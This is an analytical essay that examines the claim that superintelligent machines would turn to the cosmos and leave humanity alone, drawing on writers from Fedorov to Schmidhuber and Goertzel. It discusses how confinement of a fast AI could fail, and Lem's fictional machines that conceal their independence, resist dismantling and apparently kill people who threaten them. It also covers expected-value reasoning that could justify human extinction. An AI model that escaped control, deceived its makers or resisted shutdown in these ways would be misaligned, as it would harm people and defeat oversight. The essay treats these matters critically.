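# Earlier claims that superintelligence would pursue cosmic understanding and leave humans alone

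## What the claim says and how to take it apart

Some writers on artificial intelligence claim that machines far more intelligent than people would devote themselves to understanding the universe, spread into space, and leave humanity in peace. Roboticists, physicists and computer scientists have argued for versions of this claim for decades. The best-known recent version is Elon Musk's 2023 statement about an AI whose guiding aim is curiosity. If the claim is true, people would not need to control such machines to be safe from them, because the machines would be pursuing their own aims elsewhere.

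### Four predictions

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks was used in smartphone speech software, made the whole claim in one answer to a journalist, in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He said that machines smarter than humans would be very interested in people as long as the machines did not understand life and civilisation. In the long run, they would find other machines like themselves more interesting. They would emigrate to space, which has a billion times more sunlight than Earth, and have very little to do with humans.

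That answer contains four separate predictions:

- motive: a superintelligence would want to understand the universe;
- destination: it would go into space;
- regard: it would look on humans with interest, indifference or kindness, depending on the author;
- outcome: it would leave humans alone.

Any of these can come true while the next one fails. A machine that wants to know how life began has the predicted motive, but it stays on Earth if the best evidence is in Earth's own rocks and seawater. If it leaves to look for life on other worlds, it may still regard people as a threat, since they could cut the power to equipment it left behind. Even if it bears people no ill will and finds them fascinating, it may boil away the oceans to get at the sea floor.

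Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected something close to that last case. The science-fiction writer Charles Platt interviewed him for Wired in 1995 and reported in *Superhumanism* that Moravec thought machines in space would take an interest in people as their ancestors, much as biologists take an interest in the origins of life. He also thought the machines would turn all the matter around them into more machinery, expand toward Earth and take it over. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said. The machines could afterwards recreate human society as a simulation with little effort. Moravec did not consider this extinction and compared it to children succeeding their parents. A reader told only that the machines would be interested in people would not guess the rest of his forecast.

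### The terms

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every field of thought. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify, because it cannot also draft a contract or plan a holiday. Speed alone is not enough either. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ from ours more deeply. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of thought. He believed that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, but admitted that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like. This difficulty is a problem for anyone who confidently forecasts its interests.

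A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about, such as a quiet life with their children. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same example in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), along with two stranger ones: an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another that calculates the decimal places of pi forever. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A very intelligent sand-counter is at least conceivable on that definition. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal.

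A machine could pursue understanding for its own sake or as a means to another goal, and the motive prediction is ambiguous until its author says which. A machine whose only goal was to count grains of sand would have to learn about optics, tides and erosion. For a while it might study physics as hard as any physicist, and an observer could easily think it valued knowledge for its own sake. Once it knew enough to count sand well, it would have no reason to continue. The reassuring version of the claim requires a machine that pursues understanding for its own sake, and seeing a machine study science is weak evidence that it does.

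The motive for going into space is ambiguous in the same way. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reported that Schmidhuber, at a 2016 conference, described AI scientists that would explore the galaxy out of curiosity. In a keynote the following year, which TelecomTV's *Moonshot* covered, he gave a different reason, that most resources lie outside Earth's thin biosphere. A machine might make the same trip out of curiosity or to get energy. Energy is useful for nearly any purpose, which is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. A machine that left Earth for more sunlight would therefore reveal little about its final goals.

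A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how much an agent wants it. Suppose a woman chooses each morning between her bicycle and a bus that always runs late. She gives 10 to arriving dry and on time, 6 to arriving dry and late, and 4 to arriving wet and on time. For each choice, she multiplies the number for each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, the bicycle comes to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 and the bus to 6, so she cycles. With an 80 per cent chance of rain, the bicycle drops to 5.2, so she takes the bus. Few people carry such numbers in their heads, but writing them down makes clear what an agent cares about and what it leaves out.

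The cyclist's utility function leaves out the snails on the cycle path, so two mornings that differ only in how many she crushes get the same score. In this claim, a machine is indifferent to humans in the same way when it has no final goal that concerns them, for good or ill. The cyclist does not hate snails, and she may know a great deal about them, but how many survive depends on where the path runs. A kind machine's utility function would give higher scores to outcomes in which humans fare well. Interest is harder to classify. A machine may study humans because it wants to understand them for their own sake, or because the knowledge is useful for something else, and neither reason includes a wish for their welfare.

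Schmidhuber regards AI's indifference to people as good news. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said that future AIs would give people about as much attention as people give ants. He argued that humans are smarter than ants but have not set out to kill them, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as all its people.

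### The intelligence explosion

Most authors who make the claim also expect machines to improve themselves faster than people can follow. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism of self-improvement in 1959 and returned to it repeatedly. Good (1962) suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to get the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more to get a baby Newton or better. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow.

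Good published his best-known version three years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens by declaring that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. Vinge quotes its central argument at length. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Of the later machines he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

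Vinge expected the process to be quick. Natural selection tests solutions in the real world, while humans can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such tests at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

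He did not expect the machine to be docile, as Good's proviso required. It would no more be humankind's tool, he wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He argued that confinement would also fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers would find a way out over years of its own time. Rules strict enough to hold the machine would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous models.

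The explosion might not happen, and Vinge described one way it could fail. If a single neuron does far more computing than most researchers assumed, the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off, because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. Good's argument also has a gap, because a better designer faces harder design problems, and his definition does not settle whether skill grows faster than difficulty.

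Proponents of the claim rely on self-improvement to different degrees. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, wrote of "freely compounding superintelligence" that would be too dangerous for Earth. Schmidhuber told BCG that perhaps ten lines of pseudocode could contain everything needed to build a continually self-improving system. Asked in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* how likely an AI was to modify itself up to massive superhuman intelligence within hours or days, he answered "High for the next few decades". The exception is the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler, who in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) expected cheaper computers and clever hackers to produce human-level AI within about twenty years. His argument includes no runaway self-improvement and requires only that the machines can live where humans cannot.

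An intelligence explosion would explain how machines became so powerful but not why they would be harmless, and people who accept the premise draw opposite conclusions from it. Vinge thought the era after humans could be "pretty bad", with physical extinction one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, expected AI to take less time to go from human level to superintelligence than to reach human level from where it was then, and thought the result could be the best or the worst thing in human history. Schmidhuber and Tipler saw nothing to fear. They differ from Vinge and Bostrom in their view of what the machines would want and do.

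### Who predicts what

Moravec's answers changed from text to text, so any comparison has to include him more than once. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he imagined most of the inhabited universe as one vast computer network, full of minds whose affairs are as far removed from human concerns as ours are from those of bacteria. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he imagined a retired humanity living on Earth on taxes from robot companies, with space left to "Exes", former companies and former humans that redesign themselves as they please.

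The AI researcher Hugo de Garis shares the cosmic vision but does not assume that superintelligence would leave humans alone. His book *The Artilect War* predicts a bitter political conflict between Cosmists, who want to build "artilects", and Terrans, who want to forbid it. Artilects are artificial intellects with capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. His essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* explains the Terrans' fear that artilects might one day, for whatever reason, see humans as a pest and exterminate them.

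| Author | Date and work | Motive | Destination | Regard for humans | Outcome for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1992, *Pigs in Cyberspace* | Discovery and trade, to gain computing space | The universe, rebuilt as computers | Rare notice, as of bacteria | Uploaded minds adapt until they are no longer human |
| Moravec | 1993, *The Age of Robots* | Each machine follows its own plans | The solar system, then the stars | Probably decent | A rich retirement on Earth, perhaps with a planetary defence |
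| Moravec | 1995, interview with Platt | Competition and efficiency | The asteroids, then back toward Earth | Interest in ancestors | Humanity soon ends; simulations recreate it |
| De Garis | 2008, *The Artilect War* | No firm prediction | Space, with the Cosmists | Possibly contempt | Possible extermination |
| Tipler | 2015, *AI's Will Save Us All* | Science without violence | The whole universe | No reason for conflict | Safety until the Sun destroys the Earth, then uploading |
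| Schmidhuber | 2017, interview in The Hindu | Curiosity | Space, for its sunlight | Interest, then indifference | No rule by machines and no deliberate extermination |

All of these writers expect the machines to go into space, but they agree on little else. The outcomes they predict for humans range from a comfortable retirement to extermination, and even the mild ones may not last. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a mailing-list post comparing de Garis with Moravec, Finney (1997) described Moravec's arrangement as a temporary stability in which the machines in space leave the Earth alone.

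It also matters which harms an author has ruled out. When the interviewer for The Hindu asked whether humans could go the way of the Neanderthals, Schmidhuber said no, because being smarter than frogs doesn't make anyone want to exterminate them. But he granted that humans have accidentally wiped out many species, including some they never knew existed. Tipler argued that humans and machines have no reason to fight, because humans need only a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet and machines can use everything else. In the same essay, he wrote that the machines would colonise the Moon and Mars, "or perhaps, take the planets apart". The only reason he gave for them to stop before they reached the Earth was that they would have so much else to use.

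## Cosmism: the spread of mind as the purpose of the universe

Well before anyone had built an electronic computer, writers predicted that mind would fill the universe. Their views are forms of cosmism, which holds that the spread of mind through the universe is humanity's task or the universe's direction, though few of them used the word about themselves. The earlier writers expected transformed humans to spread mind, while later versions gave that role to machines.

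Cosmists have claimed both that the universe has a direction, meaning that mind will spread whatever anyone decides, and that humanity has a task, meaning that people ought to spread mind but may fail. They have often treated evidence for one claim as evidence for the other. They have also disagreed about what would happen to people who stay on Earth and remain as they are.

### Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky

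Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, thought that the proper work of science was to physically resurrect everyone who had ever lived. He called this "the common task". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)*, he argued that a person one loves, unlike a citizen, cannot be replaced. A memory of the dead is not the same as the person, he reasoned, so anyone who truly loves their ancestors must want them back. Medzibrodszky, in a thesis on Fedorov, points out that Russian has two words where English has only "resurrection". Fedorov's teaching depends on *voskreshenie*, which is something people actively do, as opposed to the passive *voskresenie*.

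Fedorov's plan extended into space partly because the Earth could not hold all the resurrected at once. More than a hundred billion people have lived and died, so many of them would have to settle other worlds. Fedorov also regarded nature as a blind force that killed people through famine and plague, and he wanted humanity to take control of it. He imagined freeing the Earth from its orbit around the Sun and sailing it through space like a ship.

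In Fedorov's plan, nobody is left alone and no individual is expendable. He wanted every human being, living or dead, to become immortal, and he wrote that one should live "with all and for all". He did not think success was certain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he believed that if people refused to unite in the common task, God would instead bring about a resurrection that saved only the elect. Many readers have dismissed the project as an impossible fantasy, and his harshest critics were fellow Christians.

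Fedorov taught the young Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who became a provincial schoolteacher and in 1903 worked out the basic mathematics of space travel. Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, describes how Soviet media later told Tsiolkovsky's life as a simple story of neglected genius. In the 1920s and 1930s Tsiolkovsky also wrote philosophy, which has little of Fedorov's attachment to particular people. He summed it up in *The Cosmic Philosophy* (1981), an essay written in May 1935, a few months before his death, and first printed 46 years later in a Soviet popular-science magazine.

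Tsiolkovsky reasoned that the universe has a vast number of planets of every age, so some must have had intelligent life for billions of years longer than Earth has. Their inhabitants would travel between worlds as easily as people take a train. They would know how painful their own evolution had been and want to spare other planets the same pain. When they came to a world of primitive animals, they would destroy the animals with as little suffering as possible and settle their own perfected kind there. Tsiolkovsky asked whether this was cruel, and answered that the animals would otherwise go on killing one another in agony for millions of years.

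He concluded that the universe contains almost no imperfect or suffering life. The Earth is an obvious counterexample, so he had to explain why the advanced beings of older worlds had not cleared it of such life. He argued that even a perfect universe sometimes declines and needs fresh stock. A few late planets might produce better "fruits" than the old ones, so the advanced beings leave them to develop by themselves. He counted the Earth among these planets and wrote that she "suffers, but not without reason."

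Tsiolkovsky's advanced beings do whatever they expect to yield the most perfect life. On most primitive worlds they exterminate the existing life, and on a few they wait to see how it develops. The Earth is safe only while they expect something valuable from it. Even if they leave it alone, humans will not stay as they are now, because Tsiolkovsky expected that after a billion years nothing as imperfect as modern plants, animals or humans would exist on Earth.

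Tsiolkovsky's theory of death made the killing seem kinder. He believed that every piece of matter comes to life again and again, and that it does not notice the ages in between because the dead have no sense of time. Under what he called scientific immortality, an animal or an imperfect human can return only as a perfect creature or as something that feels no pain, such as a plant. A painless death would then leave the creature better off, but he also held that no memory passes from one life to the next, so it is hard to see how the creature that died is the one that benefits. He was also uneasy that the theory gave the people who start imperialist wars the same blissful future as Galileo.

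In his account, the expansion has more ordinary causes. A single planet is a tiny part of the solar system, so its people move into artificial dwellings around their sun and use all of the sun's energy. Because suns explode or cool, they have to learn everything about the neighbouring stars to move away from danger in time. They study the cosmos to survive, so understanding it is an instrumental goal.

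### Bernal's divided humanity

J. D. Bernal was an Irish crystallographer and molecular biologist. In *Worldly Devils*, McCray (2015) recalls that at least three of Bernal's protégées won Nobel prizes and describes him as a committed Marxist. Bernal published his short book about the far future in 1929. According to Verso's *Red Scientist*, he wrote it before and while he was becoming a Marxist.

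Bernal begins *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* by warning that "there are two futures, the future of desire and the future of fate," and that human reason has never learnt to separate them. He thought a scientist should try to put aside any wish for one future over another, then follow each line of development separately before combining them.

Bernal started from the fact that the Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output and the rest goes to waste. He imagined people building hollow globes in space, ten miles across, made mostly of asteroid material and each home to twenty or thirty thousand people. As the globes multiplied, they would compete for sunlight and for the asteroids they needed to grow. That pressure, or the approaching failure of the Sun, would force some adventurous colony to leave for the stars. Eventually people would turn the stars into efficient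 heat engines and so make the universe last many millions of millions of times longer.

Bernal called normal man "an evolutionary dead end," and his colonists would not keep their human form. After sixty to a hundred and twenty years of ordinary life, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making, a person would give up the body and live on as a brain in a cylinder, with mechanical senses and limbs. Several brains could join into a compound mind that, barring accidents, would never die, because new members would replace old ones. Synthetic parts would slowly replace living cells.

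Bernal thought that, if modern tendencies lasted, these beings would devote much of their activity to understanding the universe, and would organise their machinery for discovery instead of production. Schmidhuber later ascribed the same motive to machines, but Bernal did not think it would make anyone safer. He thought the dangers would not shrink as wisdom grew, because beings with more knowledge and stronger desires would be more daring and would risk their own destruction. He regarded this daring as the essential quality of life, and supposed that happiness would turn out not to be life's purpose. He granted that the programme must look pointless to people in the present, but replied that modern civilisation might not have impressed an educated Athenian either.

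Bernal did not expect everyone to change. He guessed that scientists, technicians and people who thought like them might form a tenth of the population, and that they might separate from the rest. For the time being, humanity stayed together because science needed workers and recruits from the wider society, and because scientists felt loyal to their fellow humans. Bernal expected both ties to weaken, and wrote of the scientists that "their curiosity and its effects may be stronger than their humanity."

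He described two possible fates for the people who stayed behind. If the new beings and the old could not both fit in the same world, the new beings, being better organised, would have to reduce the numbers of the old "in self-defense" until the old ones no longer seriously inconvenienced them. But if people had already begun to settle space, there would be "a very convenient solution". The new beings would live in space and regard the old humanity with "a curious reverence", leaving it in undisputed possession of the Earth. The Earth might become a human zoo, so intelligently managed that its inhabitants would not know they were there "merely for the purposes of observation and experiment".

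The word "experiment" matters because an experiment can interfere with its subjects in ways that observation does not. A naturalist who watches badgers from a hide leaves them alone, but a researcher who infects half of the setts with tuberculosis to see how it spreads does not, though the badgers may be equally unaware of both. Bernal set no limit on the experiments, and the people in his zoo could not object to one because they would not know that it was happening. Their possession of the Earth would go undisputed only because they did not know that anyone else controlled it.

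The zoo also depends on the new beings being able to live elsewhere before they need room on Earth. Otherwise, Bernal's argument leads to the cull. He recommended the zoo because it should please both sides, giving the scientists knowledge and the humanists a good life on Earth. He did not mention any right of the old humanity to its planet. He gave "about an even chance" to the whole scheme of transformation, or something like it, but did not say how likely the zoo was, which is only one of the scheme's possible endings.

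### From the noosphere to a universe that wakes up

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected mind to converge on Earth before it went anywhere else. His superiors did not let him publish *The Phenomenon of Man*, which came out in 1955, after his death. He argued that matter becomes more conscious as its organisation becomes more complex. In his account, life had covered the Earth with a biosphere, and humans had added a layer of thought, the noosphere. Because the Earth's surface is limited, a growing population must live closer together, and its thought must become more tightly connected. Teilhard expected this process to end at the Omega Point, where minds would unite with one another and with God and leave matter behind.

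Teilhard thought the outcome good because love would bring it about and because each person would become more fully themselves in the union. But he accepted that humanity might split, with only part of it choosing to join the union. The biologist Peter Medawar dismissed most of the book as nonsense in a 1961 review. Its central law is hard to test because Teilhard gave no way to measure the consciousness of a molecule or a cell.

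Tipler borrowed the name Omega Point for a theory in physics. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he supposed that the universe would eventually stop expanding and collapse. By then life would have spread everywhere, beginning with probes that build copies of themselves, and it would steer the collapse so that space shrank faster in some directions than in others. The resulting temperature differences would supply unlimited energy as the end approached. A computer that keeps speeding up can perform infinitely many steps in a finite time. If its first step takes half a second, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, all the steps together take one second, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Minds running on such a computer would experience the last moments of the universe as eternity.

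On this theory, life must expand to survive, and ordinary humans die out along the way. The minds that exist near the end of the universe bring everyone back as simulations, if necessary by simulating every possible human being, since their computing power has no limit. Tipler thought they would do this because they would be altruistic and it would take almost none of their resources. His theory revives Fedorov's idea of resurrection but leaves the work to beings of the far future, so once again the machines could let humanity disappear and still keep the promise.

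The cosmologist George Ellis, reviewing the book in *Nature*, called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which counts against the collapse that Tipler's forecast requires. Tipler answered that life itself would cancel the acceleration. In Bernal's terms, this puts the future of desire in place of the future of fate. It is difficult to see what evidence could count against the forecast if life will always do whatever is needed to make it come true.

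In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil described a spread of intelligence that does not require a collapse. He divided history into six epochs according to where information is stored and processed, starting with atoms, then DNA, brains and technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with its technology. In the sixth, "the universe wakes up" as intelligence spreads out from the Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation.

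In Kurzweil's view, intelligence spreads because each stage of evolution uses the products of the last to build the next one faster. He expected intelligence to leave the Earth once it had used up the local capacity for computing. He considered the process good, and even spiritual, because he saw evolution moving towards more knowledge, beauty, creativity and love, qualities that believers say God has without limit.

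In Kurzweil's account, ordinary humans mostly merge with the machines. He regarded the resulting civilisation as human because it would derive from human beings and their technology. By that definition, humanity survives even if every person now alive has died and only machines remain, so its survival does not mean that anyone's grandchildren will be safe.

### Forecasting expansion and praising it

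The AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguished forecasts from hopes more carefully than most. *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010) opens with ten convictions adapted from a list by the futurist Giulio Prisco. Among them are that people will merge with technology, spread to the stars and roam the universe, and that intelligent life will become the main factor in the evolution of the cosmos. Prisco explains in a note that "will" means he and his friends want these things, are confident they can do them, and intend to try, not that they are inevitable. Goertzel likewise presented cosmism as a set of values that a person may adopt or not, and that no science or mathematics can prove correct.

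People can predict an outcome without praising it, or the reverse. De Garis's Terrans take the prospect of godlike machines seriously but want to forbid them. Fedorov praised the common task without assuming that anyone would take it up.

Tsiolkovsky often moved from what would be good to what is true. In his 1935 essay, he asked what meaning the universe would have if intelligent life did not fill it, and why the energy of so many suns should go to waste. Those questions support his forecast only if the universe avoids waste. Later in the essay, he considered whether the wicked meet retribution after death. He reasoned that this would be useful, so "why shouldn't it be!", but conceded that science could not confirm it. In *Citizens of the Universe*, he stated the hope more plainly, as a wish that the intellect should "dominate in the world".

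The reverse inference, from where evolution is heading to what is good, is equally weak. Evolution also produced the tapeworm, and the fact that tapeworms have spread widely doesn't show that they are good.

If mind will fill the galaxy, as forecast, the expansion will include the Earth unless there is some reason to make an exception for it. Even if filling the galaxy is good, that does not give anyone a reason to keep eight billion humans if other minds could use their planet to think more or enjoy themselves more. To conclude that humans survive unharmed, a cosmist needs a further premise about humans themselves, and whoever holds power by then has to accept that premise.

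Goertzel's cosmism has three basic values: joy, growth and choice. In *Joy, Growth and Choice* (2009), a draft chapter on his blog, he wrote that a cosmos without individuals could have growth and joy, but choice requires individual minds, so choice is the value that does most to protect people. The finished book has a chapter on whether cosmism advocates human extinction. In it, Goertzel answered that forcibly abolishing humans would violate cosmism, and that nobody should have to become transhuman against their will.

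He thought this protection should not allow those who chose to remain "legacy humans" to reduce the joy, growth and choice of others. If the only options were a static, fascist world of humans and a joyful, free world without them, he would prefer the latter. He thought such a conflict extremely unlikely, because humans would have too little power to disturb the minds that came after them.

Being weak might not keep humans safe. It removes the motive of self-defence, which drove Bernal's cull, but others may still want the land a harmless population lives on, and that population could not resist them. Goertzel values choice, but this would restrain machines only if they valued it too. He is more hopeful about what they would value because he disputes the orthogonality thesis. He admitted that any guarantee of human well-being for eternity would be "bloody hard to come by". He thought it more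 feasible to come close to guaranteeing a peaceful, gradual ascent for humans who wanted to expand their minds, so the people who most want to stay as they are would have the weakest assurance.

Goertzel also mentioned a theory in which every advanced civilisation either destroys itself or passes into some higher realm of mind, where it loses interest in less advanced civilisations and no longer sends them radio signals. This would explain why astronomers have heard nothing from other civilisations, but so would there being no others to hear from. The lack of signals also isn't evidence of how a civilisation treated the less advanced inhabitants of its own planet.

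### Future minds and present people

Most people would think it a terrible loss if humanity died out next century and nothing ever thought or felt again, even if the last generation lived well and died peacefully. If they are right, it matters that minds exist in the future, and it is hard to say why this should matter only on Earth. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, so anything people care about must move or end. The best argument for cosmism is that spreading minds beyond Earth could prevent the loss of all minds.

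The argument is stronger because the Earth receives so little of the Sun's energy, one two-billionth by Bernal's figure. The Earth now supports about eight billion people. Colonies that caught all of the Sun's energy and used it equally well could support two billion times as many, or 1.6 × 10^19, around a single star.

Their lives might also be better than any that humans can have. Bostrom argued that human ways of being are a tiny part of what physics allows, and that other parts may contain extremely valuable ways of living, feeling and thinking. An ape asked to plan the future of apes might have requested more figs but would never have thought of the string quartet, so people's inability to picture these lives is weak evidence against them.

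The same arithmetic can also justify killing everyone on Earth. Suppose that only the total number of good lives matters, and that a plan would kill all 8 billion people on Earth but raise the chance of filling the solar system by one in a billion. The plan would add 1.6 × 10^19 ÷ 10^9, or 16 billion, expected lives, twice as many as it would end.

Few cosmists have written down such a sum, but Tsiolkovsky reasoned similarly when he called the suffering of the Earth imperceptible in the ocean of cosmic happiness. In *Theorems of Life (As an Addendum and Clarification on Monism)*, Tsiolkovsky (2015) advised readers to look at life "from the height of space", which is too far away to see any particular person.

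The objection to this kind of cosmism is that it values mind in the abstract over the people who exist. If an agency offered to take away a couple's daughter and give them a cleverer, happier child, they would refuse, and no one would think they had miscalculated. They love their daughter, and the other child's happiness would not make up for what happened to her. Fedorov based his whole philosophy on that thought. People who welcome digital minds as the next step in cosmic evolution, reportedly including the Google co-founder Larry Page, still have to explain what the new minds would owe to existing ones.

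Replacing humanity with something better could be a gain if creating a happy mind does good in the same way as protecting one that already exists. If it does not, the loss of everything to each person killed is not offset by sparing the new minds a loss, since minds that are never created have nothing to lose. But anyone who takes this second view will struggle to explain why it would be so bad if humanity ended peacefully with a last generation.

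A cosmist can try to combine the desire for a vast future with a refusal to sacrifice the lives of people who have not agreed to it. Goertzel's emphasis on choice suggests this position. Someone once asked him whether he would stop his work if he knew that developing AI would directly harm a massive number of people. He replied that a path that required massive destruction was probably suboptimal, and that people could find a better one. He called this obsoleting the dilemma. The reply does not cover what he would do if nobody found a better path in time.

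## Machines that outgrow Earth: Lem, Moravec and de Garis

Decades before Goertzel hoped that people could create greater minds without massive destruction, the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, in *Imaginary Magnitude*, imagined machines that outgrew humanity and left it almost unharmed. His story "Golem XIV", published in Polish in two stages in 1973 and 1981, contains nearly every part of the claim that superintelligence would turn to the cosmos and leave people alone, but it also features a machine that probably kills people who get in its way. Hans Moravec and Hugo de Garis later made similar forecasts in earnest, and each described how machines that had left Earth could still threaten it.

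### Golem XIV

The story is a book of lectures by a computer, with a foreword and an afterword by fictional scientists. The Pentagon spends decades trying to build a computer that can direct American strategy better than any general. Instead of teaching the machines ethics, its engineers build in loyalty to the national interest, the Constitution and the President. They intend this loyalty to work like the sexual urge, which nobody can abolish by an act of will. A professor, Eldon Patch, warns that an advanced enough computer may question every value its makers have given it, and that if it cannot defy an order directly, it can find a roundabout way. The White House dismisses his warning.

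The later machines prove him right. Golem XII, as chief of the general staff, measures a general's intelligence and then refuses to work with him. Its successor, Golem XIV, tells a meeting of military experts that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or in America's place in the world, and does not back down when they threaten to dismantle it. A machine called Supermaster declares that geopolitical problems are nothing compared with ontological ones, about what exists and why. The most powerful machine, Honest Annie, completes nine months of education and then stops answering anyone. The government has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers" ("luminal" because they compute with light).

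The Pentagon lends Golem XIV and Honest Annie to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Golem lectures to invited guests. Irving Creve, the scientist who wrote the foreword, explains that people have nothing to fear from such machines because they do not care about power or applied science. Golem shares only one trait with humans, an intense and purely intellectual curiosity. Creve and his colleagues disagree about whether that curiosity extends to people. One colleague thinks Golem is not interested in them because it can learn nothing essential from them, while Creve thinks they interest it as a species but not as individuals.

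Golem explains its independence by the order in which minds evolved. Animals had an instinct for self-preservation before they had intelligence, and intelligence developed to serve that instinct. Golem argues that intelligence can therefore exist without serving such an instinct, and that its makers failed to control Golem because they did not understand this. It says it can still choose by calculation, but calculation can only find the best way to reach a goal, and something else has to supply the goal. Golem's goals come from curiosity, although its engineers never meant to build a curious philosopher. Lem gave a reason why the machine might drop its makers' goals, but no equally good reason why curiosity should replace them.

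Golem also didn't tell anyone that it was turning itself from a tool into an independent agent. It later compared its silence to that of Daedalus, who did not tell King Minos what feathers and wax could do. By the time its makers learned that it wanted only to think, they could no longer have stopped it from doing something worse.

Honest Annie is the more dangerous machine. In the afterword, another of Creve's colleagues describes terrorists who tried to destroy both computers with a truckload of dynamite. First the truck's brakes jammed, and then the radio detonator failed. Two of the plotters came down with meningitis, their replacements were burned in a fire, and finally the dynamite exploded during loading and killed four people. Each accident happened farther from the institute than the last. The narrator believes, but cannot prove, that Annie caused them all. He compares her to a man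 who waves flies away from his papers and, when they keep coming back, gets up and swats them without wondering why they came.

Annie left humans alone as long as they did not disturb her. But people might disturb her without knowing it, because she did not speak to them and they could not ask what would disturb her. The terrorists next built an atom bomb to force the government to destroy the machines, and the narrator thinks the result might have been catastrophic if the government had given in.

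Golem, by contrast, considered violence senseless, like trying to make the angles of a triangle add up by hitting it, so it saw no point in forcing humanity into an ideal order. But the narrator notes that only Golem thought this way. Annie was the stronger of the two, and people's safety depended on her.

One night both machines drew extra electricity for a few minutes and then fell silent for good, though their hardware stayed in place. Most investigators thought the damage they found inside Golem was deliberate, meant to prevent anyone from reviving it. The narrator does not know whether the machines set out on a cosmic journey in some invisible form or failed in the attempt, but he thinks they could not have developed further on Earth. In its last lecture, Golem had suggested that older minds elsewhere in the universe had been collapsing stars for millions of years in search of knowledge,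 which it called destructive work, and that astronomers mistook the side effects for natural events.

The departure was not a forecast. Lem later explained that many of Golem's views were exaggerated versions of his own, but that he did not share its contempt for human emotions, and that readers should take its parting from humanity "with tongue in cheek". The description of *Golem XIV* on his official website, Lem.pl, calls the departure "inexplicable". The story is good evidence that the idea and some of its dangers were already in circulation by 1981, but it is not evidence of how real machines would behave, because Lem invented the behavior of the machines in it.

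### Moravec's route into space

Moravec began with hardware, estimating in 1993 that matching the human retina took a billion calculations per second, about what an average supercomputer could do, and that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion. Computers had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, supercomputers would close the gap in about 27 years, though he allowed that it might take up to fifty. He expected general-purpose robots to reach the level of reptiles first, then of mammals and primates, and to reason like people by about 2040.

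Moravec then argued that when robots replace people in farming and manufacturing, workers lose the wages they used to spend on services such as haircuts and concerts, and robots do not replace them as customers. Money then collects with the owners of the companies, and in the extreme case warehouses fill with goods that nobody can afford. His answer was the retirement on company taxes, which would begin as ordinary pensions, with the retirement age falling gradually to birth. He expected voters to insist on something like this, and robots would have no vote with which to oppose them. He compared the result to the oil-rich Gulf states and to a lazier Switzerland.

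He relied on built-in laws to keep the companies loyal. In each company's artificial mind, powerful modules would make plans and much simpler ones would decide which outcomes were desirable. People would write the laws into the simple modules, perhaps all of corporate law, including human rights and anti-trust rules, and give each rule a weight in case two of them conflicted. Such a company would not want to cheat. It might still find "creative interpretations" of its laws, so people would need to tune it for a while to make sure it followed the spirit of the laws.

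Moravec also planned for failures. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against an outlaw, either by refusing to do business with it or by using force. Anti-trust rules would break up any company that grew too large. If something in the solar system threatened the Earth, people could extend the police clauses into a planetary defence.

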